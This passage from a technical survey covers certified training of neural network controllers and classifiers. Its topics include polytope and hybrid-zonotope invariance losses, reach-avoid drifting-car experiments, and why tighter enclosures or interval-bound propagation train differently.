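The three numbers are redundant, so many formulas recover the state from them. For example, $x_1$ equals both $y_1$ and $y_3 - y_2$. All the formulas agree on the plane, but they can give different interval bounds. On the face $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, the sum always changes at the rate $-2$. The usual least-squares formula gives the bound $-4/3$, while $x_1 = y_3 - y_2$ and $x_2 = y_2$ give exactly $-2$. Harapanahalli and Coogan therefore train the choice of formula together with the network's weights, and report that this was crucial in practice.

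If $\overline{e}_i$ is the highest rate on the upper face $i$ and $\underline{e}_i$ the lowest rate on the lower face, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda \sum_i \big[\max(0,\ \overline{e}_i + \epsilon) + \max(0,\ \epsilon - \underline{e}_i)\big],$$

where $L_{\text{data}}$ is an ordinary task loss, $\lambda$ is a weight and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. Training stops as soon as every $\overline{e}_i$ is at most zero and every $\underline{e}_i$ is at least zero, which proves invariance.

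The stopping rule omits the margin, as it must for some polytopes. In the hexagon above, the cart can be at position 1 with velocity 0, so the highest rate on that face is 0 for any controller, and the safety part of the loss cannot fall below $\epsilon$.

### A segway and a line of vehicles

The first test was a simulated segway whose three states were its tilt, speed and tilt rate. Each of the 11 parameters in its equations could be off by up to 2%. The network, with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons, learned to imitate a standard linear controller while keeping a given polytope invariant. Training took 595 steps, according to the version Harapanahalli and Coogan published in 2026 under the same title.

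*FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method used for comparison. It trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function, which decreases along every trajectory. It then certifies an invariant set by checking samples on the set's boundary, using bounds that also cover the states between the samples.

| Method | Volume of the invariant set | Total time |
|---|---|---|
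| Polytope training | 0.00152 | 150 seconds |
| FI-ODE | 0.158 | 2,758 seconds |

Polytope training was 18 times as fast as FI-ODE, but its set was about 100 times smaller by volume, or nearly five times smaller in each direction. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE gets a larger set because it can shape the set during training, while their polytope stays fixed. The segway's polytope had only three pairs of faces for three states, so there was only one formula for recovering the state. The test therefore doesn't measure how much training the choice of formula helps.

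The second test did use redundant coordinates. It simulated a platoon, a line of vehicles that each behave like the cart above, with limited acceleration and disturbances of up to 10%. All the vehicles used the same network, with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Every third vehicle was a leader, which measured its own state and its distance from other leaders, and the rest measured only their neighbours.

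| Vehicles | States | Setup, seconds | Training, seconds | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 35.8 | 6.9 | 724 |
| 10 | 20 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 725 |
| 16 | 32 | 128 | 170 | 807 |
| 22 | 44 | 264 | 408 | 890 |
| 28 | 56 | 478 | 1,040 | 1,267 |

The time per training step rose from about 0.01 seconds for 4 vehicles to about 0.8 seconds for 28. It grew somewhat faster than quadratically with the number of states, but far from exponentially. ART's input boxes could multiply exponentially with the dimension, whereas this method needs only one bound per face of the polytope, or 168 bounds for 28 vehicles. These timings are the strongest evidence that training with enclosures can scale to systems with many states, at least when a suitable polytope is known.

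Harapanahalli and Coogan chose a polytope for the platoon that limits the first vehicle's position and velocity to at most 0.1 each and their sum to at most 0.08. At the largest position, the velocity is therefore at most $-0.02$, which exactly meets the margin of 0.02 in the loss. The platoon had no task loss, so the controller only had to keep the vehicles in the polytope, and the experiment doesn't measure how well it drove them.

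### A safe set that is not convex

Chung and Kousik applied their hybrid-zonotope loss to forward invariance because a convex safe set can't bend around an obstacle. They describe Harapanahalli and Coogan's method as the only earlier one that handled neural network controllers, but FI-ODE had also done so.

Their method needs a system with affine dynamics that moves in discrete steps. They used the cart again, with

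$$x_1' = x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + 0.1\,u,$$

where $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ are the next position and velocity. The next state depends on both the current state and the controller's output, so the reachable set of outputs alone isn't enough. A hybrid zonotope can hold all pairs $(x, \xi(x))$, and an affine map of this set gives the next states exactly.

The safe set was the union of two convex regions, and for each region there is a controller that keeps the system inside if it starts there. Switching between two such controllers could keep the system in the safe set, but a ReLU network is continuous and can't switch abruptly. Chung and Kousik used a network with one hidden layer of three neurons. They first trained it to imitate a poor controller that let some states leave the safe set.

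The collision set contained the next states that fell inside a large box but outside the safe set. Most of its complexity came from this unsafe region, which needed 22 binary coefficients, while the safe set needed one and the neurons needed three. Training took 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds to make the controller forward-invariant. Each gradient step took 0.017 seconds, and each exact check took 0.016 seconds.

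This is the first demonstration of such training on a non-convex safe set, but the system has two states and no disturbances, which makes it much simpler than the platoon. The equations also only approximate a real cart, which would move $0.005u$ further in each step if the motor applied a constant acceleration. The proof covers the states at the end of each step but not the motion in between.

### Why the outer box has to be large

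The unsafe region is everything outside a bounded safe set, so it is unbounded, but a hybrid zonotope is always bounded. Chung and Kousik therefore had to truncate the unsafe region, and kept only the part where position and velocity both lie between $-150$ and $150$.

With a smaller box, training could more easily have emptied the collision set without making the controller safe. The set is empty when all the next states are in the safe set, but also when they are all outside the box. With a radius of 5, a controller that accelerates a stationary cart at more than 50 would send it out of the box in one step, and the check would find no collision. With a radius of 150, the acceleration has to exceed 1,500. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such a controller when it starts from one with moderate outputs.

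A large box makes this failure unlikely but doesn't rule it out. If the safe set is in one piece, the set of next states is too, because the controller is continuous. If that set doesn't touch the unsafe region, it lies either entirely inside the safe set or entirely outside the box, so computing the next state for a single starting state shows whether the failure occurs.

A smaller difficulty is that the boundary of the safe set also belongs to the unsafe region, so a next state exactly on the boundary counts as a collision even though it is safe. Chung and Kousik suggest enlarging the safe set by a small $\epsilon$ when computing the unsafe region. This would remove the false alarm but weaken the proof, because a next state could then lie up to $\epsilon$ outside the safe set, and the check does not cover where the system goes from there. Keeping the stricter test and accepting an occasional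 false alarm preserves the guarantee.

### Parking a drifting car

In the second demonstration, a simulated car has to drift sideways into a parking space between two obstacles. This is a reach-avoid problem, in which the car must reach a goal at a given time without hitting anything. Chung and Kousik treat the car as a black box, meaning they run it and record its motion but don't use its equations.

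The speed at which the car enters the drift and the angle at which it brakes hard determine each manoeuvre. The trajectory model, a network with four hidden layers of six ReLU neurons, learns from recorded runs to predict the car's displacement given these two parameters and the time. A second network, the policy, has 20 hidden neurons and sets the parameters based on the car's starting position.

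Connecting the policy to the model gives one larger ReLU network. Its input set contains all starting positions in a square with sides of 0.2 and all times from zero to the end of the manoeuvre, $t_f$. The reachable set contains every predicted pair of time and position. Since time is an ordinary input, the set has no gaps between time steps.

The unsafe region combines both requirements:

$$U = \big([0, t_f] \times (O \oplus B \oplus E)\big) \ \cup\ \big(\{t_f\} \times ((X \setminus G) \oplus E)\big).$$

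Here $O$ contains the obstacles, $B$ is an outline enclosing the car, $E$ is a box covering the model's prediction error, $G$ is the goal and $X$ is again a large outer box. The symbol $\oplus$ means enlarging one set by adding every point of another set to each of its points. The first part of $U$ represents collisions at any time. The second part represents ending outside the goal, so the requirement to reach the goal is also written as a region to avoid.

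Training changes only the policy, because the model has to keep matching the car's behavior. The policy started with the middle of the permitted range for both parameters, which made the car crash. After 80 iterations, which took 13.7 seconds, the exact check found no collisions.

The unsafe region limits only time and position, so the policy can still choose parameters outside the range used in the recorded runs. The error box $E$ wouldn't cover those parameters, so a complete proof must also show that the policy's outputs stay in that range.

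### Searching for a manoeuvre instead

Chung and Kousik compared the trained policy with NeuralPARC, an earlier method for the same problem from *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability* (Chung, Jung and colleagues, 2024). NeuralPARC also learns a ReLU model of the trajectories, but then searches for safe parameters without changing any weights.

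The search uses the fact that the model is affine on each of its linear regions, or modes. In each mode, it works backwards from the goal:

1. Shrink the goal and enlarge the obstacles by the prediction error.
2. Compute the polytope of all starting positions and parameters for which the model ends in the shrunken goal.
3. Enclose the starting positions from which the car would hit an enlarged obstacle during any time step.
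4. Sample points from the polytope until one lies outside these enclosures, or move on to a neighbouring mode.

On the parking problem, the model had 75 modes. Computing the safe starting positions and parameters for all of them took 9.5 seconds, and finding a safe sample took another 0.6 seconds per mode on average.

These times are close to the 13.7 seconds of training, but training produces a policy for one set of starting positions, while NeuralPARC also computes where the car can safely start. Once trained, the policy outputs parameters in less than a millisecond. If no safe manoeuvre exists from the chosen starting square, training can only fail, but NeuralPARC may find a better place to start. NeuralPARC's computation grows with the number of modes and time steps, whereas the size of Chung and Kousik's hybrid zonotope doesn't depend on the number of time steps.

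A larger trajectory model can make the search faster despite having more modes. In the original NeuralPARC experiments, widening the four hidden layers from six to eight neurons raised the number of modes from 68 to 203, but the average time to find the first safe manoeuvre fell from 3.1 to 1.9 seconds. The larger model predicted the car's motion more accurately, so the obstacles needed less enlargement and more of the modes contained safe manoeuvres.

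### The guarantee depends on a sampled error

Both methods' proofs are about the trajectory model, and they apply to the car only if the error box $E$ covers the difference between the model's motion and the car's. Chung and Kousik estimate this error by running the car with random parameters, comparing its motion with the model's prediction and taking the largest difference. NeuralPARC does the same, with separate errors for each time step.

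The largest error in a sample can't exceed the true maximum and is usually smaller. Samples can miss a narrow range of parameters with a large error, just as they can miss a narrow range of unsafe inputs. The guarantee in the NeuralPARC paper's title therefore depends on an assumption, which Chung and colleagues state. They also list the dependence on the number of samples as one of the method's main limitations.

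A sample of measured errors can bound the probability that a new error will be larger than all of them. Suppose someone measures one error in each of $n$ independent random runs that weren't used to train the model, and then in one more run of the same kind. Each of the $n + 1$ errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the new error exceeds all the earlier ones with a probability of at most $1/(n + 1)$. This bound is about 0.01% for 10,000 runs but 1.6% for 60 runs, and it applies only to a single error at a single time.

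Chung and colleagues tested NeuralPARC on a model racing car, about a tenth of full size, which had to drift into a gap between two parked cars of the same size. They sampled 60 parameter settings, and the search found a safe manoeuvre after 13.4 seconds. A motion-capture system guided the car to the start of the drift, after which the car followed a fixed sequence of commands without feedback. The car repeated the manoeuvre ten times and reached the goal without a collision every time, although its path varied considerably.

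Ten successes are encouraging, but a manoeuvre with a 25% failure rate would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The test also used a search rather than training with gradients from reachable sets. Harapanahalli and Coogan tested their trained controllers only in simulation, and so did Chung and Kousik, so the hardware result supports the trajectory model and the error estimate more than the training methods.

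### Tracking with backward reachable sets

Reachable sets can also guide a controller's training without proving that the controller is safe. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, train a controller to follow a planned path past obstacles. They compute a backward reachable set around each point of the path. Each set is a zonotope of states from which some permitted control input leads into the next zonotope despite disturbances, and the last zonotope lies in the target area. A controller that always moves the state from one zonotope into the next is therefore safe.

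They train a separate network for each step of the path. It receives 70 states sampled from the current zonotope, many of them near the boundary, where control is hardest. For each state, the loss expresses the predicted next state in the coefficients of the next zonotope, which they first shrink to leave room for disturbances. If $m$ is the size of the largest coefficient, the penalty is

$$m + 0.1\,e^{\max(m - 1,\, 0)}.$$

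The next state is inside the shrunken zonotope if $m \le 1$. The first term pulls the state towards the centre, and the exponential term grows quickly once the state is outside. Another term penalises control inputs that can differ greatly from the planned ones. The loss resembles the collision loss of 2021, which also measured the size of coefficients, but the newer loss covers only the sampled states.

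Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained controller has no formal guarantee, so they use conformal prediction, a statistical method based on the symmetry argument above. For each of three paths, they simulated a car 1,000 times with random starting states and disturbances, and every run avoided the obstacles and reached the target. By symmetry, the next run is safe with a probability of at least 99.9%.

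This probability is an average over repetitions of the whole test, including the 1,000 simulations. If 0.3% of all runs were unsafe, 1,000 safe runs in a row would still occur about 5% of the time. The claim also assumes that future disturbances follow the same distribution as the simulated ones. The simulated disturbances were three times as large as those in the problem statement, which makes the test harder. But independent random disturbances rarely push in the worst direction at every step, and Harapanahalli and Coogan's guarantee also covers disturbances that do.

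Training took seven to nine minutes per path. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the zonotope of starting states used in training for one path by up to 30%, all the simulated runs were still safe. From one starting state outside the zonotope used in training, the network reached the target, while a controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step found no valid input.

Xu and colleagues chose statistics instead of a proof because tools that verify neural network controllers work only for systems with few state variables and over short periods. The backward reachable sets offer a way around the limit to short periods, since a proof would only need to show that each network moves every state in its zonotope into the next zonotope. Each check covers a single step and starts from a known set, so enclosure errors don't build up along the path. The car has only three state variables, so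 each check would be small, but Xu and colleagues did not attempt the proof.

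## Why the training can stall or fail

As with barrier certificates, a positive safety loss at the end of training can mean that no safe network of the given size and layout exists, that gradient descent did not find one, or that the network is already safe but the check is too loose to confirm it. An exact verifier can identify the last case by confirming that the network is safe, but it can't tell the first two apart because it examines only one choice of weights at a time.

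### Problems without a solution

If training can change all the weights, a safe network nearly always exists, because a network that always gives the same safe output is enough. A controller has less freedom because the machine's dynamics also determine the next state. For example, no weights can keep the cart in a box from every starting state, because a cart that starts in one corner will leave the box whatever the motor does.

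Chung and Kousik acknowledge that their method can't determine whether a problem has a solution, so training on an impossible problem continues until someone stops it. They suggest training the input set together with the network, which might produce a set that a controller can keep invariant.

If the dynamics are affine and the safe set and the set of permitted control inputs are both convex polytopes, linear programs can determine before training whether any controller keeps the system safe. For each corner of the safe set, an LP checks whether some permitted input keeps the next state in the set. A safe controller exists exactly when every corner has such an input, because any safe state is a weighted average of the corners, and the same average of their inputs leads to an average of safe next states, which is safe by convexity. The test does not show whether a network with only three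 neurons can represent such a controller. If the safe set is non-convex, the test can still show that no safe controller exists, but passing it does not prove that one does.

### Gradients that cancel or vanish

Even when a safe network exists, the gradients from different unsafe regions can cancel. Suppose the reachable set is $[-1, 1]$, and the outputs from $-2$ to $-0.5$ and from 0.5 to 2 are unsafe. Let $c$ be the centre of the reachable set and $g$ its radius. For $c$ between $-1.25$ and $1.25$, the interval formula for the 2021 collision loss gives

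$$\ell_{\text{upper}} = 1 - \frac{1.25 - c}{g + 0.75}, \qquad \ell_{\text{lower}} = 1 - \frac{1.25 + c}{g + 0.75}.$$

Both losses are 0.286 at the start. Their slopes with respect to the centre are 0.571 and $-0.571$, which add up to zero. In fact, the sum of the losses is

$$2 - \frac{2.5}{g + 0.75},$$

which doesn't contain $c$ at all, so a small random shift of the centre doesn't help. Only the radius has a slope, 0.816. The gap between the unsafe regions is 1 wide, so the set fits only once its radius is below 0.5. (A set of radius 1 would also be safe with its centre beyond 3 or $-3$, but the gradient doesn't lead there.) If another part of the problem keeps the radius at 1, training stalls.

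Adding the losses can also hide a collision. With $c = 0.3$ and $g = 0.4$, the reachable set is $[-0.1, 0.7]$, which overlaps the upper unsafe region, but the lower loss is negative enough to make the sum $-0.17$. Setting negative losses to zero before adding them prevents this, and the upper loss then moves the centre down.

Another option is to train on the largest loss alone, but this loss has a kink where the two losses are equal. With a step size of 0.1 and a centre near zero, the centre jumps back and forth across zero by about 0.06 per step. The radius still shrinks, but by about 0.04 per step instead of 0.08. In a larger network, the same switching occurs whenever a different piece of the reachable set becomes the worst one. Each gradient applies to only one piece, so a step that improves that piece can make another worse.

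When the two centres coincide, the gradient of the 2021 loss has no defined direction. This is usually harmless, because a tiny shift of the centre restores a full-sized gradient. The exact 2025 measure, the scaling factor $r^*$, can have a more serious problem. Where $r^*$ is stuck at zero, a tiny shift doesn't change it, so training has no gradient to follow.

This measure can also jump. Suppose a network's output is zero except for a spike between $x = 0.2$ and $x = 0.4$, which reaches the height $h$ at $x = 0.3$. The input set is $[-1, 1]$ and outputs from 1 to 3 are unsafe. With $h = 1.01$, the unsafe input closest to the centre is $x = 0.299$, so the loss is 0.70. With $h = 0.99$, the network is safe and the loss is zero. Just before the jump, the slope of the loss with respect to $h$ is only about 0.1. At that slope, $h$ would have to fall by 7 to bring the loss to zero, but a fall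 of about 0.01 is enough. The loss measures how close the unsafe inputs are to the centre of the input set, which can be a poor guide to how much the weights have to change.

### Why tighter enclosures can train worse

The tightest enclosures are often the hardest to use for training by gradient descent. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) trained image classifiers with five enclosures. It measured each enclosure's tightness on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, as the area under the curve of the share of images verified, plotted against the perturbation radius. The last four columns of this table list the percentage of test images verified after training, at a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

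| Enclosure | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | FashionMNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | No | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 22.8 |
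| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | Out of memory |

DeepZ uses zonotopes and gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's method. hBox handles affine layers exactly but encloses each uncertain ReLU in an interval. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. Intervals gave the best result in five of the six tests, including two that the table omits.

Training can fail even when suitable weights exist. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that networks verifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. They also prove that if one enclosure is always at least as tight as another, the best possible network for the tighter one has at least as high a verified share. hBox is always at least as tight as intervals, yet its result on the fully connected MNIST network was 17 points lower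 than the result with intervals, so gradient descent must have missed better weights.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties. An enclosure is continuous if its output bounds never jump when the weights change gradually. CROWN lacks this property because it chooses between two lower bounds for each uncertain ReLU, zero and the argument itself, depending on which encloses less area. Their example is the network

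$$y = \text{ReLU}(x + w) + 1, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

where $w$ is the only weight. For $w$ between $-1$ and $1$, the lowest output is always 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 as long as $w \le 0$, but for positive $w$ it is $w$. Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.001 therefore lowers the bound from 1 to 0.001. If outputs below 0.5 are unsafe, this tiny change causes a false alarm. The gradient then raises $w$ to 0.5, although lowering it by 0.001 would be enough. The interval bound is exactly 1 throughout.

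hBox jumps when an uncertain neuron becomes always on, because it then replaces the loose interval by the exact relation. For $\text{ReLU}(x + w) - \text{ReLU}(x + w)$, which is always zero, its lower bound approaches $-2$ as $w$ rises to 1 and then jumps to 0.

The other property, sensitivity, measures how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift all first-layer weights along the gradient by a distance $\delta$ and express the output bounds as ratios of polynomials in $\delta$. The sensitivity is the highest degree that can occur. For intervals and hBox it is 1. The slope that DeepZ and CROWN use for the upper side of a ReLU, $u/(u - l)$, is itself a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, so the degree grows with every layer. With $M$ neurons per layer and $B$ further blocks of one ReLU and one affine layer after the first, it can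 reach

$$2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}.$$

Two hidden layers of 10 neurons allow a degree of up to 600. Functions of high degree can have many local minima, where gradient descent can get stuck. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the degree and does not depend on the sizes of the coefficients.

The table fits this explanation, since only intervals have both favourable properties. But the five enclosures differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one property. Jovanović and colleagues ran a more direct test by widening the intervals before each ReLU. In one version, they widened every interval by 2, which keeps the bounds continuous. In the other, the extra width varied between 0 and 2 and jumped at evenly spaced points. On the convolutional MNIST network, the continuous version reached 73.4%. The discontinuous version reached 78.3% with one jump per unit, 68.0%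 with 100, 24.9% with 300 and 11.3% with 1,000, which is about the score of a classifier that always answers "1". Frequent jumps ruined training, but with one jump per unit, the smaller average width more than made up for any harm.

Jovanović and colleagues then tried to repair the tighter enclosures, but fixing one property usually made another worse. For example, a continuous version of CROWN was much looser and performed worse than the original. None of the repaired versions beat intervals.

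### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, left the enclosures unchanged and smoothed the loss instead. They replace the loss at the weights $\theta$ by its average over randomly perturbed weights,

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(\theta + \sigma \eta)],$$

where $\eta$ contains independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbations. They prove that the average is continuous and infinitely differentiable even if $L$ jumps, as long as $L$ doesn't grow too fast. The value of $\sigma$ matters a great deal. On one small network, $10^{-6}$ left a bad local minimum in place, $5 \times 10^{-5}$ removed it, and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ made the loss almost flat.

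No program can compute this average exactly for a real network. One of their two approximations, PGPE, evaluates the loss at 256 copies of the weights, paired so that the two copies in each pair have opposite perturbations. It estimates the slope from the difference in loss within each pair, so it needs no derivatives. They compared PGPE with ordinary gradients on a small convolutional network, using DeepPoly, which gives the same bounds as CROWN. They used an exact verifier to measure the percentage of robust images.

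| Images and radius | Intervals, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

Smoothing improved DeepPoly in three of the four tests and made it better than interval training at the two small radii. Ordinary interval training remained the best at the large radii. PGPE is otherwise a weak optimiser. Interval training lost three to four points when Balauca and colleagues used PGPE for it. However, the PGPE runs started from networks already trained on adversarial attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

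The other approximation, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two perturbed copies of the weights and is up to 40 times as fast. But a gradient contains no information about a nearby jump. In the example with CROWN's bound, let $w = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The bound is flat on one side of the jump and has a slope of 1 on the other, so RGS gives 0.5 on average. This has the wrong sign, since the slope of the smoothed bound is about $-3.5$ because the drop from 1 to 0 outweighs the rise after it. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't provably recover the smoothed gradient when the loss is discontinuous.

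RGS still worked well in practice. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, a network with 281,000 parameters reached 45.36% when trained with intervals, 53.16% with DeepPoly, and 54.91% with DeepPoly and RGS. The best method combining intervals with adversarial training reached 53.81%. Looser bounds don't always train better, since DeepPoly beat plain intervals by almost eight points even without smoothing.

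Loose bounds also make it possible to train larger networks. The combined method reached 63.24% on a network with 17 million parameters, for which DeepPoly was too computationally demanding. The best DeepPoly result was 59.34%, on a network with 1.25 million parameters. Intervals have kept their lead since then. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the method of choice because they are easy to optimise, and according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods build on them.

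### Settings that decide the outcome

The logarithmic barrier in Chung and Kousik's surrogate loss also smooths a kink. Consider two intervals whose radii add up to 1 and whose centres are a distance $c$ apart. The 2021 collision measure is then $|c|$, the smallest $v$ with $v \ge c$ and $v \ge -c$. Adding a barrier of weight $\mu$ to both conditions changes the solution to

$$v = \mu + \sqrt{\mu^2 + c^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial v}{\partial c} = \frac{c}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + c^2}}.$$

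At $c = 0.01$, the slope is 0.995 for $\mu = 0.001$ but only 0.1 for $\mu = 0.1$. A larger $\mu$ makes the slope change more gradually from $-1$ to $1$ but also increases the error in $v$, much as a larger $\sigma$ does in Gaussian smoothing. This fits Chung and Kousik's advice against a very small $\mu$.

The paper's relaxation also keeps the triangle around each ReLU fixed as the weights change, which may help training. If each neuron had its own range, its triangle would change with the weights, and some of the sensitivity of DeepZ and CROWN could return.

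Chung and Kousik report that training the cart's controller was highly sensitive to its settings, including which coefficients of the safe set the measure scales. This set has nine continuous coefficients and one binary coefficient. Scaling all nine continuous coefficients gives a poor gradient because the set is empty whenever their limit, $r$, is below 1. The matrices in the paper show that the set is the union of a hexagon and a parallelogram, each of which requires two coefficients to equal 1. These are $z_6$ and $z_8$ in the hexagon, where one of the equations reduces to $z_6 + z_8 = 2$, and $z_2$ and $z_4$ in the parallelogram.

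They scaled only the first five coefficients instead. This lets the hexagon shrink, but the parallelogram still disappears as soon as $r$ is below 1. Suppose training has made every state in the hexagon safe, but some states in the rest of the parallelogram still lead out of the safe set. Then $r^*$ is exactly 1, so the exact loss is zero and has no slope, even though the controller is unsafe. Training succeeded anyway, probably because the surrogate loss lets the binary coefficient take intermediate values.

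The successful run used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. Training failed to reach a safe controller when the learning rate was too high or when it used plain stochastic gradient descent. Plain gradient descent probably failed because its steps are proportional to the slope, so they are tiny where the loss is nearly flat and too large where it is steep. Adam adjusts the step for each weight to the size of its recent gradients. However, Chung and colleagues used plain gradient descent successfully in 2021. Chung and Kousik don't report how many settings or starting weights they tried, so we don't know how often the training fails.

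### A convergence theorem for interval bounds

For interval training, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove that gradient descent succeeds under certain conditions. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\, \text{ReLU}(w_r^\top x),$$

and sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of $f$. Each $a_r$ is $1$ or $-1$ at random and stays fixed. The weights $w_r$ start as independent standard normal numbers, and training changes them by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss is the logistic loss (a standard loss for two classes) of the interval bound on the worst output.

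There are $n$ training inputs with $d$ entries each. Every entry lies between the perturbation radius $\epsilon$ and 1, and no input is shorter than some positive length. No two inputs may be parallel, even after any permitted perturbation. The theorem then requires a small radius and a wide network:

$$\epsilon \le C_1 \frac{\delta^2 \lambda_0^2}{d^{2.5} n^4}, \qquad m \ge C_2 \left( \frac{d^{1.5} n^4}{\delta^2 \lambda_0^2 - C_3\, \epsilon\, d^{2.5} n^4} \right)^2,$$

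together with a second limit on $\epsilon$, which is roughly proportional to $\delta\lambda_0/(d n^2)$. Here $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ don't depend on the number of neurons. If all the conditions hold, training reaches zero certified error on the training data with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. (The printed theorem has a plus sign in the width condition and some different factors. The formulas here follow from the proof.)

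The number $\lambda_0$ comes from a matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes the bounds for the others. Wang and colleagues average this matrix over the random starting weights, and $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average. As long as the weights stay close to their starting values, the matrix hardly changes and the loss falls exponentially. In a wide network, each neuron's weights need to move only a little, so the loss can reach its target before the weights move too far.

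Widening the network (increasing $m$) doesn't help if $\epsilon$ is too large. The weights can safely move far enough for training to continue for a time proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. But the upper bound on the initial loss contains a term proportional to $\epsilon\sqrt{m}$, so the time needed can grow just as fast. The permitted radius is also extremely small, since $d^{2.5}n^4$ is about $10^{23}$ for $n = 10{,}000$ images of $d = 784$ pixels.

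Wang and colleagues tested networks of this kind on the MNIST digits 2 and 5, keeping the radius fixed throughout training. At a radius of $\epsilon = 0.04$, the training error was still far from zero even with 80,000 neurons. At larger radii, it stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The theorem can't explain these failures because it gives only sufficient conditions. They do fit the experience of Gowal and colleagues, who had to increase $\epsilon$ gradually.

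Neither Chung and colleagues nor Chung and Kousik prove a comparable theorem for their exact-set losses. They prove that their measures correctly identify an empty collision set, which supports the final check but doesn't describe how the weights change during training. The termination results for counterexample-guided repair assume that every retraining step succeeds, so they don't show that training will succeed. Wang and colleagues' proof would be hard to transfer because it relies on tiny input boxes and on most neurons keeping their on/off state during training, whereas a controller's input set covers its whole operating range.

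### Combining safety with the task

The task loss adds another gradient that can oppose the safety gradient. Return to the two unsafe regions around a gap from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, and let the network be $y = gx + c$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. If its task is to reproduce $y = x$, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{(g - 1)^2}{3} + c^2.$$

The best safe network has $c = 0$ and a radius just below 0.5, with an error of about 0.083.

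The simplest way to combine the losses is to add a penalty to the task loss. The penalty is the sum of the two collision losses, with negative values set to zero, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gradients balance at a radius of 0.85, and training converges to an unsafe network. At a radius of 0.5, the task loss has a slope of $-0.333$ and the penalty has a slope of $1.6\lambda$, so safety requires $\lambda$ to be at least 0.208. Above this value, the minimum is at 0.5, where the sets still touch, and a small margin in the loss is enough to separate them. Squaring the collision losses would make the penalty smoother, but its slope would be zero at the boundary, so without a margin every finite $\lambda$ would leave a small overlap. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) also uses a penalty, adding terms based on interval bounds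 to the ordinary training loss.

Alternating between task steps and safety steps avoids having to choose a weight. In the order that Chung and colleagues used, with steps of size 0.1, the example becomes safe after six iterations. Task steps then widen the set until it overlaps the unsafe regions again, and the next safety step shrinks it. From then on, each iteration ends with a radius between about 0.36 and 0.48, so the network is safe but never quite the best one. In the reverse order, some iterations would end with an unsafe network. A program should therefore save the safe network with the lowest task loss instead of keeping the last one.

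Constrained optimisation adjusts the balance automatically. One common method starts with $\lambda = 0$ and raises it in proportion to the remaining overlap, so $\lambda$ can approach the required 0.208 without anyone knowing this value in advance. For future work, Chung and colleagues suggest an active-set method, which treats the constraints that currently limit the solution as equations and lowers the task loss along the boundary they define. Both methods need useful gradients, so they can't prevent stalls where the safety loss is flat. Chung and Kousik designed their loss to work alongside others, but their benchmark doesn't test this.

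Research on image classifiers shows that the chosen balance between ordinary and verified accuracy can strongly affect how methods compare. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) criticise the usual practice of reporting one setting per method. They instead search for each method's Pareto front, the settings for which neither ordinary nor verified accuracy can improve without lowering the other. Their automated search varies all the settings together, including the learning rate, training radius and loss weights. A fast, incomplete verifier guides the search because exact verification of every candidate would take too long.

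Many published settings were poorly tuned, and recent progress was smaller than earlier comparisons had suggested. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did best where ordinary accuracy was high, while MTL-IBP, which adds a weighted interval loss to an adversarial loss, gave stronger guarantees.

The 2021 experiment by Chung and colleagues also shows only one point on such a trade-off. Each run took five hours, so finding more points would have taken weeks. An earlier benchmark of certified training needed 250 runs for some searches. With Chung and Kousik's method, that many runs would take less than three and a half hours, even if each took as long as the slowest run in their benchmark.
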